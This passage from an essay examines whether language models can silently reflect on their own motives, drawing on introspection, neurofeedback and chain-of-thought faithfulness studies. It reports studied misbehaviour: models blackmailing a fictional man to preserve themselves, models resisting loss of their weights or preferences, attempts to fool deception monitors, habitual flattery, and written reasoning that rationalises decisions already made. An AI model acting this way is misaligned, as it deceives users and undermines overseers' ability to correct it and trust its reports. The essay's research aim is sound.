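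This experiment counts against the claim that models can tell when someone has tampered with their hidden states. It counts less clearly against monitoring, because a prompt about being obsessed with bread presumably also makes the hidden states represent bread. A model that reported an intrusive thought about bread might then be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might be unable to identify where a thought came from. Their more serious objection is that detection doesn't require representing a thought as a thought. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grew too long could do well on Lindsey's test.

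A mechanism that detects unusual states would not be expected to respond to an inclination that training has made normal. If a model flatters users in every conversation, its flattery will not register as unusual.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments, closer to the model's own inclinations, asked Claude to say the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but Lindsey filled in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually said that it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended and make up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect.

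So the model seems to use its earlier hidden states, which contain something like a plan for what to say. It wrote nothing between the sentence and the planted word, and nobody had told it to introspect. The mechanism may still be quite simple. Lindsey suggests that attention could compare the word in the text with the one the model had been about to produce.

The result matters for reflection because the earlier state is the model's own and concerns its next action. But the comparison only establishes whether the word matched the plan. A model that had planned to call the meal-kit business "bold" would pass the check whether or not it should have planned to.

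### Learning to control hidden states

People can learn to regulate their brain activity if they see a running score of it, a technique called neurofeedback. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this for language models. They showed the models a series of sentences about good and bad behavior, each with a label of 0 or 1 computed from the model's own hidden states. The models then did one of three tasks:

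- They predicted the label of a new sentence.
- They wrote a sentence of their own that should earn a given label.
- They tried to shift their hidden states toward a given label while processing a sentence that the researchers had supplied.

The models had some success at all three tasks, though much less when they couldn't choose the sentence. Predicting the labels may not require self-monitoring, even though the labels come from hidden states that no reader of the text can see. A model that sees "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" with one label and "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" with the other can guess the pattern from the sentences. When Singh and colleagues used labels based on an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, with no such pattern to find, accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

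They found a similar shortcut in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). Models in that study had to classify how strongly they held a belief, such as that the capital of France is Paris, when the prompt offered evidence that it was Rome. Classifiers that saw only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models, whose successes had looked like preliminary evidence of monitoring.

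Requiring a model to control its hidden states while its text stays the same is a better test, because the model can't succeed by choosing suitable words. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, had four models repeat one sentence 50 times and showed them a score after each repetition. The models had to maximize the score without knowing what it measured. It sometimes rewarded hidden states typical of positive sentences and sometimes those typical of negative ones. In 45 of 120 comparisons, the results differed significantly in the right direction, but all the differences were small, and most occurred with one of the three datasets. The hidden states often became more positive regardless of which direction was rewarded.

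*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test with ten models and 42 ways of computing the score. When models could write their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But other models' scores moved by similar amounts when they read its sentences, so its success didn't seem to depend on special access to its own states. The researchers then supplied the same sentence at every turn, so the models wrote nothing. Seven models showed no control. The other three scored up to two points higher when told to raise the score than when told to lower it.

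Because this small effect is hard to explain by anything in the text, it is better evidence of control than the much larger effects in the earlier work. Baldelli and colleagues don't claim it is introspection, since a model might respond to its score without representing the state behind it. They also tested whether eight models could fool monitors trained to detect things such as deception. None learned to lower a monitor's score, though one could raise it.

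Models do much better when they are told which state to have. Lindsey told Claude models to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while *not* thinking about them. Every model represented aquariums more strongly in the first case, though it wrote only the sentence. But the models may have used the same mechanism that prepares them to talk about a topic, and a model can follow this kind of instruction without observing itself. When told not to think about aquariums, most of the models still represented them more strongly than if nobody had mentioned them. Baldelli and colleagues cite a broader study in which the forbidden concept was no easier to detect than if nobody had mentioned it.

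### Models that describe their own tendencies

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) distinguishes introspection about current states, such as an injected thought that lasts for one reply, from introspection about traits, such as a tendency to flatter that persists across conversations. The best-known result on traits comes from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) by Jan Betley and colleagues, which Lindsey summarizes. They fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models called themselves risk-seeking when asked to describe their attitude when deciding between two lotteries. In a related experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to apply randomly chosen weights to the factors in a decision, and the model could report these weights without having seen its own choices.

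The reports were therefore not inferences from choices the models had written in the conversation. This doesn't show that the models inspected their own motives. In another experiment that Lindsey describes, training a single steering vector produced both the risky choices and the self-description. Lindsey takes this as a sign of an introspective mechanism. But if the vector makes everything about risk more prominent, it could produce the choices and the word "risk-seeking" separately. The description would then be accurate without being based on the model's tendency to take risks.

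It is also unclear how much models know about their ordinary behavior. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behavior predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by simulating its response to an imagined situation. The flattering model could use simulation to predict that it would call the plan bold, but not to find out why.

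*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports worse results for models without such training. When models had only a description of a situation, what they said about their own behavior had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). With more information, the correlation rose to 0.24, but *other* models' answers about themselves predicted the behavior better, at 0.35. The models seem to know roughly how AI systems behave and to apply this to themselves. Training a model on records of its own behavior could improve its predictions but also changed the behavior, which makes it harder to get an accurate self-description.

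Some kinds of training produce more informative reports. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a model that had learned to tell obvious lies had also become misaligned more broadly. After extra training in reporting on itself, it correctly described the broader behavior in 420 of 500 responses, whereas it gave no correct reports without that training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models learned to make decisions long before they could faithfully report how they made them, and that the ability to report then appeared quite suddenly.

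Self-descriptions can also change with behavior. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models that had become misaligned described themselves differently after retraining. We would expect this if the descriptions depended in some way on the models' tendencies, but something that changed both the tendencies and the descriptions would explain it just as well as self-inspection.

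### Evaluating a motive

Even if all these reports were accurate and came from self-inspection, a model that calls itself risk-seeking could still be like any of Frankfurt's three addicts. It might be pleased with its taste for risk, regret it, or have no attitude to it. To tell these apart, an experiment would have to find an assessment of the motive and show that the assessment can change whether the model acts on that motive. None of the experiments above did this, although a few came close in some respects.

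The confidence experiment has the right structure, because the model uses an internal estimate of its own performance to decide whether to go ahead. But that estimate is only about whether an answer is correct. The flattering model could be certain that the meal kits lose money and still praise them, so we couldn't tell from its confidence in its figures whether it approved of the praise.

The silent "BUT" in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment was something like an objection, and it appeared when Claude's reply went against its preference. But nothing in the experiment involved evaluating the preference itself.

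*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) comes closest to showing that how a model thinks of itself can affect which motives it keeps. The researchers trained versions of five models to identify with different things, such as their weights, a single running copy, a goal or a set of preferences. The training texts contained no preferences, intentions or actions. Afterwards, the models more often rejected operations that would end whatever they had learned to identify with. Versions that identified with their preferences rejected losing them 24 percentage points more often than the original models, and versions that identified with their weights rejected losing those 45 points more often.

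The models protected their weights in much the same way as their preferences, so they were apparently defending whatever they had learned to regard as themselves, whether or not it was good. Protecting a preference therefore need not mean endorsing it. Similarly, a smoker may refuse to quit because "I'm a smoker" without having asked whether the craving is worth keeping. The researchers did not test whether the models had silently weighed reasons for or against the preferences they defended.

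Researchers might extend experiments with injected thoughts to motives. Lindsey asks whether models could recognize injected representations of preferences or behavioral tendencies, as they sometimes recognize an injected representation of "bread". A positive result would show that a model can notice a planted motive. The flattering model would also have to notice a motive it already had, and then find a reason against it.

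## What would a silent process have to do to count as reflection?

Suppose an experiment showed that a model detected its own tendency to flatter and toned down its praise, without writing out any deliberation. Whether this was reflection would depend on what makes written deliberation count as reflection.

### The argument from equal function

Maya writes in her diary, "I only want a cigarette because Dan is having one, and I don't want to smoke just to fit in." Then she goes home without smoking. This is about as clear a case of reflection as anyone could ask for, but the writing may not be what makes it one:

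1. The diary entry is reflection because of what it does. It singles out a craving, weighs it against something else Maya cares about, and changes how she acts.
2. A process that produces no words could do the same things.
3. So a process that produces no words could be reflection.

The first step is plausible because words alone are clearly not enough for reflection. Someone who copied out the same sentences to practice their handwriting would not be reflecting. Andy Clark and David Chalmers rely on a similar idea in *The Extended Mind* (1998), where they count a process outside the head as part of a person's thinking if people would readily call it thinking had it happened inside the head. The argument from equal function goes in the opposite direction, from reflection on the page to processes in the head or in a network's hidden states that do the same job.

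An opponent could reply that words matter because other people can read the diary and Maya can return to it next week. But these are also functions of the entry. If reflection requires them, a silent process must perform them too, which it may or may not be able to do. The argument therefore allows requirements that are hard to meet in silence, and rules out only a requirement for sentences that make no difference.

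### A thermostat that corrects itself

If only function matters, reflection might turn up in absurd places. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was willing to credit even thermostats with beliefs. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, uses the term liberalism for the mistake of ascribing mental properties to things that don't have them. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, accuse behaviorists of liberalism for looking only at a system's inputs and outputs, but Block argues that functionalists make the same mistake.

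An ordinary thermostat is not a counterexample to the argument, because it has no states about its own states. McCarthy thought that the machines built so far rarely had beliefs about beliefs. But a self-tuning thermostat could record that it tends to heat the room two degrees too far, and from then on switch the heater off earlier. Described loosely, it has registered a tendency of its own, judged it faulty by some standard and corrected it permanently, which is everything that Maya did.

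The remedy is to describe more exactly what Maya did. A process is a good candidate for reflection if it meets five conditions:

- It represents one of the agent's own attitudes as the agent's own.
- It assesses that attitude against other things to which the agent is committed.
- The assessment can change what the agent does.
- The assessment draws widely on the agent's commitments and is not one isolated check.
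- The result persists across situations.

None of these mentions words. They would be of little use, though, if nobody could tell whether a model met them.

### Borrowing from tests for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, faced the same problem with belief. Researchers had trained probes to read from hidden states whether a model took a statement to be true, but it was unclear what the probes had found. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling an internal state belief-like:

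- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, and rephrasing a sentence does not change it.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to output.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and none is enough alone. One set of probes was over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France." Coherence alone is also too weak, since a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent without being the model's own belief.

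To show that a model uses an internal state, researchers have to intervene on it. In one imagined example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" toward false and it starts recommending a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state as a belief.

Most of this carries over to reflection, but accuracy carries over only in part. Researchers can check whether a model accurately represents its inclination to flatter by counting how often it flatters, but they have no answer key for which of its motives it ought to approve of.

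### A verdict on one's own motive

Maya might think that smoking to fit in is pathetic and never apply this to herself. Similarly, a model can represent flattery in a novel, or in another chatbot's reply, without representing its own flattery. The self-tuning thermostat can't distinguish its own behavior from another device's. It stores a number about its overshooting, but nothing in it marks the number as its own, because it could not represent any other device's overshooting.

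To show that a model meets this condition, researchers would need to find a state that is active when the model is about to overpraise but not when it reads someone else's overpraise. Strengthening that state should then make the model act and report as if it were about to flatter, not just mention flattery more. As with the risk-seeking models, the state might still cause a correct report directly. Tests with planted concepts partly avoid this problem, because a vector for "bread" has no direct link to the idea of having had a thought planted. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work in which light fine-tuning taught models to detect planted concepts with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts they had not been trained on. Naming matters as much as detecting, because a model that sensed something wrong with its reply but mistook its flattery for haste would be assessing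 an inclination it didn't have.

The thermostat also doesn't assess anything in the relevant sense, because its target temperature is fixed and overshooting always counts as an error. Maya's wish to fit in counts against the cigarette tonight, but on another evening it might be a good reason to join a dance. When an agent assesses a motive, the verdict depends on how the motive fits with other things the agent cares about, so changing those should change the verdict. If researchers suppressed a model's representation of the user's savings, its disapproval of praising the plan should weaken. If the disapproval stayed the same, it would look more like a reflex against praise. To show that concern for people's savings is a commitment of the model, researchers would also need evidence that this concern guides the model in other tasks.

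*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports something like this kind of verdict. In a test like Lindsey's with aquariums, Claude was told *not* to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and usually failed. In 93% of trials, a word beginning with "fail" was among the strongest word-linked patterns, compared with 17% for the same model before its training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively read this as the model appraising its own thinking. They have not shown that the failure itself caused the pattern. The standard was also an instruction in the prompt, not a commitment that Claude is known to have independently of it.

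The condition that an assessment *can* change what the agent does must not be too strict. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug every time, yet he disapproves of his craving. In *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, Hatcher (2022) describes Zac, who steals a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow. The belief gives him pause, but an unconscious wish to impress his dead father moves him to take the bag anyway. Hatcher argues that Zac can be to blame because, with his mind just as it was, the belief could have led him to leave the bag alone. Disapproval that doesn't prevent an action can count as part of reflection for the same reason, that it could have prevented it.

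The silent "BUT" that appeared when Claude argued against its own preference could have been an objection that was outweighed, or it could have had no effect on the argument. Researchers could strengthen it gradually to see whether Claude began to correct itself, and remove it to see whether Claude argued more wholeheartedly. They would have to keep its strength within the range that occurs naturally, since strong enough steering can make a model do almost anything.

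### Levy on integration

A verdict can meet all of these conditions and still seem too narrow to be the agent's. For example, a filter might detect when the model is about to flatter, check whether money is at stake, and if so cut the praise. Neil Levy's book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) gives a reason to require more. Caruso (2015) sets out the argument in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*. Levy holds that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of the facts that make it good or bad. By "conscious" he means, roughly, that the information guides what they do and that they can easily recall it in response to ordinary cues, not that they have any particular experience.

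Levy relies on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems. Without this broadcast, people can still do complicated things by following action scripts, Levy's term for well-practiced sequences of actions that run to the end once triggered. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who was later acquitted, drove 23 kilometers and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. He could follow the streets, but her pleas did not stop him. On Levy's account, his actions never interacted with his beliefs, concerns and goals, so they did not express his view of anything.

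The filter resembles a script in this respect. It responds to money but not to the user's grief, a promise the model made earlier, or the fact that the plan is a joke. It corrects the model's flattery, but the correction is hardly the model's view of that flattery.

Levy's claims about the brain are controversial. Hatcher notes that Chandra Sripada denies that flexible behavior needs this kind of wide integration, while Liad Mudrik and colleagues deny that only consciousness can provide it. If Mudrik and colleagues are right, a process could integrate information widely without being conscious, which helps the case for silent reflection. Sripada's objection matters less here, because even if a narrow process can respond flexibly, its verdict is more plausibly the agent's if much of what the agent cares about had a chance to affect it.

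In *Explicit Reasons, Implicit Stereotypes and the Effortful Control of the Mind*, Vierkant and Hardt (2015) raise a more awkward problem in response to an earlier article by Levy. They argue that implicit biases, which are automatic associations about social groups, are themselves broad, organized and sensitive to reasons. In one experiment, for example, such biases weakened when white participants took the perspective of a black person. In one of their examples, Joel sincerely rejects sexism but finds a male candidate more "competent" than a female one, because his bias is part of how he makes sense of the world and affects how he sees them both.

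But this shows only that the bias influences much of what Joel thinks. For Joel to have reflected on the bias, much of what he thinks would have to contribute to a verdict on it, and his belief that men and women are equal never affects it. A model's inclination to flatter could likewise influence every reply without the model's honesty or concern for users ever affecting that inclination.

It is possible to test what feeds into a result. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a small language model whose parts can communicate only through a shared workspace. One part knows who holds each object, and another knows where each person is. In one of their examples, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The model has to say where the football is. He and Wu then replaced the message from the first part with one from a different story, in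 which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. Three answers were possible:

- "Room" would mean that the second part had ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" would mean that it had merely passed on an answer worked out elsewhere.
- "Hospital" would mean that it had combined the news about Bill with its own knowledge of where Bill was.

The model gave the combined answer in 97% of such cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. Other workspace models ignored the message or just passed it on, and two that differed only in their training data behaved differently. Neither measuring accuracy nor cutting the channel could distinguish them. So a system can have a workspace without integrating anything, and a word-linked pattern for "flattery" in Claude would not show that the rest of what Claude represents had affected it.

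### Does the result have to last?

The self-tuning thermostat keeps its correction for years, so the persistence condition does not exclude it. The condition is meant to rule out verdicts that depend on incidental wording. If the model would have reached a different verdict had the user written "startup" instead of "business", that verdict is weak evidence of what the model values.

Persistence is the easiest condition to overstate. If Maya reflected on her smoking last night and lost her memory this morning, she still reflected. Persistence is better understood as a condition for treating her conclusion as something she values. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs in language models must be stable over time, partly because a standard model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next. Such a model has to reach its verdict again in each conversation, but its disposition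 to reach the same verdict can persist.

Researchers could check for this by giving a model many plans, poems and amateur diagnoses that invite flattery, in varied wording and several languages. A probe trained to read the model's verdict in the business-plan cases should also work on the poems, much as the uniformity standard requires for belief. The verdicts may differ, since praising a child's poem may be fine, but they should differ only for reasons that bear on flattery.

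### Could a hidden state take the place of a sentence?

Bermúdez would object that no hidden state could support reflection, because people can reflect on a thought only if a sentence shows them its structure. His argument requires that the vehicle of the thought have separable parts and be accessible to the thinker.

Lindsey and colleagues showed that hidden states can have separable parts by replacing Texas with California while leaving "capital" in place. A thought about flattery would also have to attach "bad" to the flattery and not to the plan. To show that a hidden state encodes this attachment, researchers would have to move "bad" from the plan to the flattery, change nothing else, and find that the model stopped criticizing the plan and started restraining its praise. Nobody seems to have done this for a model's own motives.

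Access is harder to translate, since Bermúdez means conscious access. A functional version would require that many different operations be able to use the state. In an example Dehaene and colleagues describe, the researchers changed Claude's word-linked pattern for the language of a passage from Spanish to French. Claude then said that the language was French, that its word for hello was "Bonjour" and that the country's old currency was the franc. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, so that task evidently relies on other states. One hidden state thus served several kinds of inference, as a sentence can. The state also lasts longer than it may seem to, because the model can keep using it at later positions.

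In the article Vierkant and Hardt discuss, Levy also favors explicit beliefs because people can find contradictions in them by applying logical rules. Vierkant and Hardt accept this but point out that people often base even explicit judgments on what is familiar or what their friends think. If reflection required formal logic, most people would rarely reflect. A hidden state could therefore carry a simple verdict on a motive, although a long chain of argument would require much more of it.

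### Training as a substitute

Suppose OpenAI's staff decide that flattery is harmful and retrain a model until it flatters less. The staff have reflected on flattery, but the model has not, even if the change is excellent. Similarly, parents may do well to bring up a child to dislike cigarettes, but that dislike does not show that the child has thought about smoking and rejected it.

Gurnee and colleagues used a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They took 10,000 tasks, let Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each one, and stopped it at a random point. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The original model wrote the answers using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model on the answers alone.

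The training taught the model what to say if asked to reflect, but never rewarded better behavior on the tasks. It still measurably improved the model's behavior when nobody interrupted it with a question. Patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honest" now appeared in the model's hidden states during the tasks, and removing them undid most of the improvement.

This comes closer to reflection than direct retraining does, because considerations the model could state influence its silent processing. But the principles came from Anthropic, and a pattern for "honest" could act as a simple nudge. The case for reflection would be stronger if the model could also use its commitments to reject an implanted principle. For example, researchers could implant a foolish one, such as always mentioning the user's mistakes first, and then describe a user who has just lost a parent. A nudge would still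 push the model toward mentioning the mistakes, but a model that assessed the principle would set it aside, ideally in similar cases too.

Training could also preserve the result of a model's own reflection. If a model worked out in text why its flattery was wrong, and its developers then trained it on that conclusion, the later disposition would be like Maya's policy about cigarettes. Ordinary retraining, by contrast, only makes the model behave as if it had reflected.

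### Three models and one business plan

Imagine that three models read the meal-kit plan. Each is inclined to call it bold but instead replies, "You would lose $3 on every kit. Fix that before you talk to investors." The first model answers in a single pass, so it must reach its verdict before it writes the first word. The second repeatedly updates its internal vectors before it answers. The third writes out its reasoning. The reply alone doesn't show which of them, if any, has reflected.

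The single-pass model needs to represent its inclination early enough to assess it, which seems possible. When a user mentioned having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, Gurnee and colleagues found patterns for "unsafe" and "WARNING" in Claude's hidden states while it was still reading the user's sentence. Before its assistant training, the same model showed only patterns such as "pain" and "now". If a reaction can form that early, perhaps an inclination to praise can too, and higher layers and later positions could then assess it.

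The most likely alternative is that training has given the model a script that cuts praise whenever costs exceed prices. Unusual cases would help distinguish the two. Suppose the user adds that the plan belongs to a character in a comedy and asks for a foolish investor's gushing reply. A model following the script would still warn about margins, whereas a model weighing its inclination to flatter against what it cares about would keep the praise. Training might have covered any one such case, so the test would need many. If a model handled most of them, and its answers changed as they should when researchers altered its representation of the inclination, there would be good reason to think it had reflected briefly.

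The looping model has time to reconsider. It could register the inclination in one loop, judge it harmful in the next, and then consider whether encouragement is worth the risk. Or it could reach its answer at once and carry it along unchanged, as Coconut models seem to have done on some puzzles. A swap like He and Wu's would help distinguish these cases. Suppose that in another conversation the same model is inclined to be harsh to an experienced founder who has asked for tough criticism, and decides that this is fine. Researchers copy the state that represents the inclination to be harsh, but not the decision, into the meal-kit conversation, where the user is an anxious beginner. If later loops ignore the copied state, the reply stays as it was. If they merely pass on what was decided in the other conversation, the reply turns harsh. If they assess the harshness in light of *this* user,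 the model should soften its tone while keeping the warning about the $3.

Even a model that writes out its reasoning, which seems the safest case, may not be reflecting. Suppose it writes, "I want to praise this because beginners need encouragement, but they could lose their savings, so I should be frank." This mentions an inclination of its own, a competing commitment and a decision, but any of these might correspond to nothing in the model. Levy describes a patient who, apparently asleep after taking a sleeping pill, sent three emails in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks. Fairly coherent text can evidently come from something close to a script.

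The model can also assess the wrong motive in its text. In a study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen that Levy discusses, people chose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. People rated whichever quality the man had as more important, so they preferred him either way. Levy argues that they checked this made-up criterion against their values but didn't assess the bias that had produced it. The writing model could do the same if it gave praise because the user mentioned a job at a famous company. Researchers could test this by changing the employer and leaving the plan alone. If the amount of praise changed but the reasoning still mentioned only encouraging beginners, the model would have examined a motive other than the one behind its praise.

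Even when the text is about the right motive, it may have no effect. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models' written reflections mostly confirm their existing answers and improve results only slightly. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) measures more specifically whether a model that has reflected on an error repeats that kind of error more often than chance would predict. Both papers study errors in tasks, but the second paper's measure would also work for flattery. A model that condemned its flattery in writing and then overpraised the user's next plan would fail. If the silent single-pass model passed its tests and this one failed, only the silent model would have reflected.

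## If the deciding happens silently, what is the written reasoning worth?

Suppose the flattering model writes, before it replies, "I shouldn't praise plans that will cost people their savings." How much we can learn about the model's values from this sentence depends on how it relates to the decision.

The sentence might be a step in the model's reasoning, like an intermediate result in a long sum. The model would then decide partly by writing the sentence and reading it back, and a different sentence could have led to a different reply. A written endorsement of this kind is very good evidence because it is part of the process that produced the behavior.

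Or the sentence might report reasoning the model had already done in its hidden states. Deleting the sentence would then change nothing. The sentence would still be informative, but only as far as the model describes itself accurately.

The sentence might also do neither. The model could have settled on its reply for unrelated reasons and added the sentence because people who give business advice often write such things. In that case, the sentence is evidence of what the model has learned to write, but tells us very little about what it values.

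### When the answer comes first

If researchers can read a model's answer from its hidden states before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning probably did not produce that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this with five small models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They told each model to think step by step and used a probe to predict its final answer just before the first word of reasoning. The table shows how often, in percent, the probe ranked a case that would end in "yes" above one that would end in "no". Guessing would give 50%. The last two columns give the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B.

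| Question | Probe, range over five models | Accuracy, answering at once | Accuracy, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behavior acceptable? | 99.3–99.8% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 98.8–100% | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 80.8–96.1% | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 68.8–87.8% | 65.4% | 89.6% |

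The probe did worst on logical deduction, where writing helped Gemma most, and was almost perfect on social behavior, where writing didn't help. Judging whether someone behaved acceptably is the task most like judging one's own flattery, which gives some reason to suspect that a model has usually already decided whether it flattered before it writes its verdict.

But a state can predict a decision without being the decision. For example, a state that represents a user's hopeful tone might predict praise before the model has decided anything. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts such as "implausible", which predict the answer in context, rather than a stored "my answer is no".

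They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could mostly reach the same answer without it. But when they substituted reasoning containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, the models changed their answers more often, and every model did so more than half the time on the anachronism questions. So the text could change an answer even when that answer was available beforehand.

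Models trained to reason at length also lean toward a choice early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two such models decide whether to use a software tool. A probe could predict the choice before the first word of reasoning, with a score above 90% on both sets of test questions. The researchers then steered the models toward the opposite choice. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

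At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of choices, and the models often wrote fluent defenses of the new choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode a choice before they deliberate in text. That seems right, but the text may still have affected the choice. The researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so they could have influenced every sentence. When steered toward using a tool, one model also changed its choice more often if it reasoned in writing (62% of cases) than if it didn't (29%). Either the reasoning helped change the choice, or the longer text just gave the steering more chances to work.

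The difficulty of the question matters a great deal. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a model's written reasoning, they predicted its final answer with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and by asking another model that could see only the text. They used MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

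On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before a reader of the text could tell which answer was coming. When asked about the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall what it meant and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in its answer had been above 90% since the first step. On the science questions, the probe, the forced answers and the reader all began near chance and improved together, though the contrast with MMLU was clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. This fits the limits on how many successive steps a model can perform in one forward pass.

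In responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization less than half as often per step as in other responses. However, these written changes of mind didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's reading. A written "wait" is therefore a sign that the model is unsure about the question, but not a reliable sign that it is changing its mind at that moment.

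If the meal-kit plan is an easy case, the model has probably settled on praise or candor before it writes about its motives. It is more likely to decide as it writes when the considerations are finely balanced and it has to work through them in turn.

### Which sentences change the outcome

A more direct test is to rerun the model from the middle of its reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this 100 times from each sentence of a solution. Reruns from the same point start with the same text and therefore the same hidden states, so they diverge only because the software picks tokens partly at random. If a sentence with a different meaning at that point tends to lead to a different answer, the choice of sentence affected the answer, whatever the model was inclined to answer beforehand.

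The researchers applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult math problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt changed the answer most. Calculations changed it less, because earlier sentences had usually determined which calculation would come next.

One problem asked how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. The model started toward 20, reasoning that each of the five digits takes four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which takes only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. Writing that sentence was clearly part of how the model worked out the answer. But Bogdan and colleagues had chosen problems that the model solved between 25%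 and 75% of the time, so the result doesn't show how often sentences matter when the model already leans heavily one way.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to something closer to a written endorsement. The researchers gave four reasoning models a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle over an affair, apparently to preserve itself. For each model, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Models often repeat an idea after it is removed, so the researchers kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer appeared.

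Removing the sentences about survival from the model's written reasoning made almost no difference to whether it chose blackmail. Removing its plans, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, made more of a difference. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were rationalizations rather than causes of the choice.

The deleted sentences evidently contributed little to the decision, but they could still have been accurate reports of it. If a model silently put its own survival first, deleting a sentence that said so would leave the motive in place, and the model would still blackmail Kyle. Deleting a sentence that had no connection to the motive would also leave the behavior unchanged. To distinguish an accurate report from an unrelated sentence, researchers would have to change the silent motive and see whether the sentence changed with it.

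A decision can also depend on both silent processing and written text. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favored a certain wrong answer, and picked out 40 chains of thought in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor. They then put the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. With the hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. The hint had biased many small choices about what to write, each of which affected what came next, rather than fixing the answer in advance.

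A model's inclination to flatter could work the same way. The model might mention the plan's strengths first, pass quickly over the costs and fail to double-check an optimistic sales forecast, all without having decided beforehand to praise the plan. The written reasoning would then produce the praise, even though the inclination behind it appeared nowhere in the text.

### Search records from the wrong maze

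Written reasoning can also hold a model's intermediate results without expressing them in its ordinary meaning. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the tokens a model writes from the meaning an English reader finds in them. The tokens could carry results from one forward pass to the next even if the model used them quite differently from how a reader would.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested how much the meaning of the written steps matters. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and the solution. The records follow exact rules, so a program could check every step the models later wrote. For a second set of models, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record for a different maze.

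| Training data | Mazes of the type used in training | Cave-like mazes of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct search records | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Records from the wrong mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

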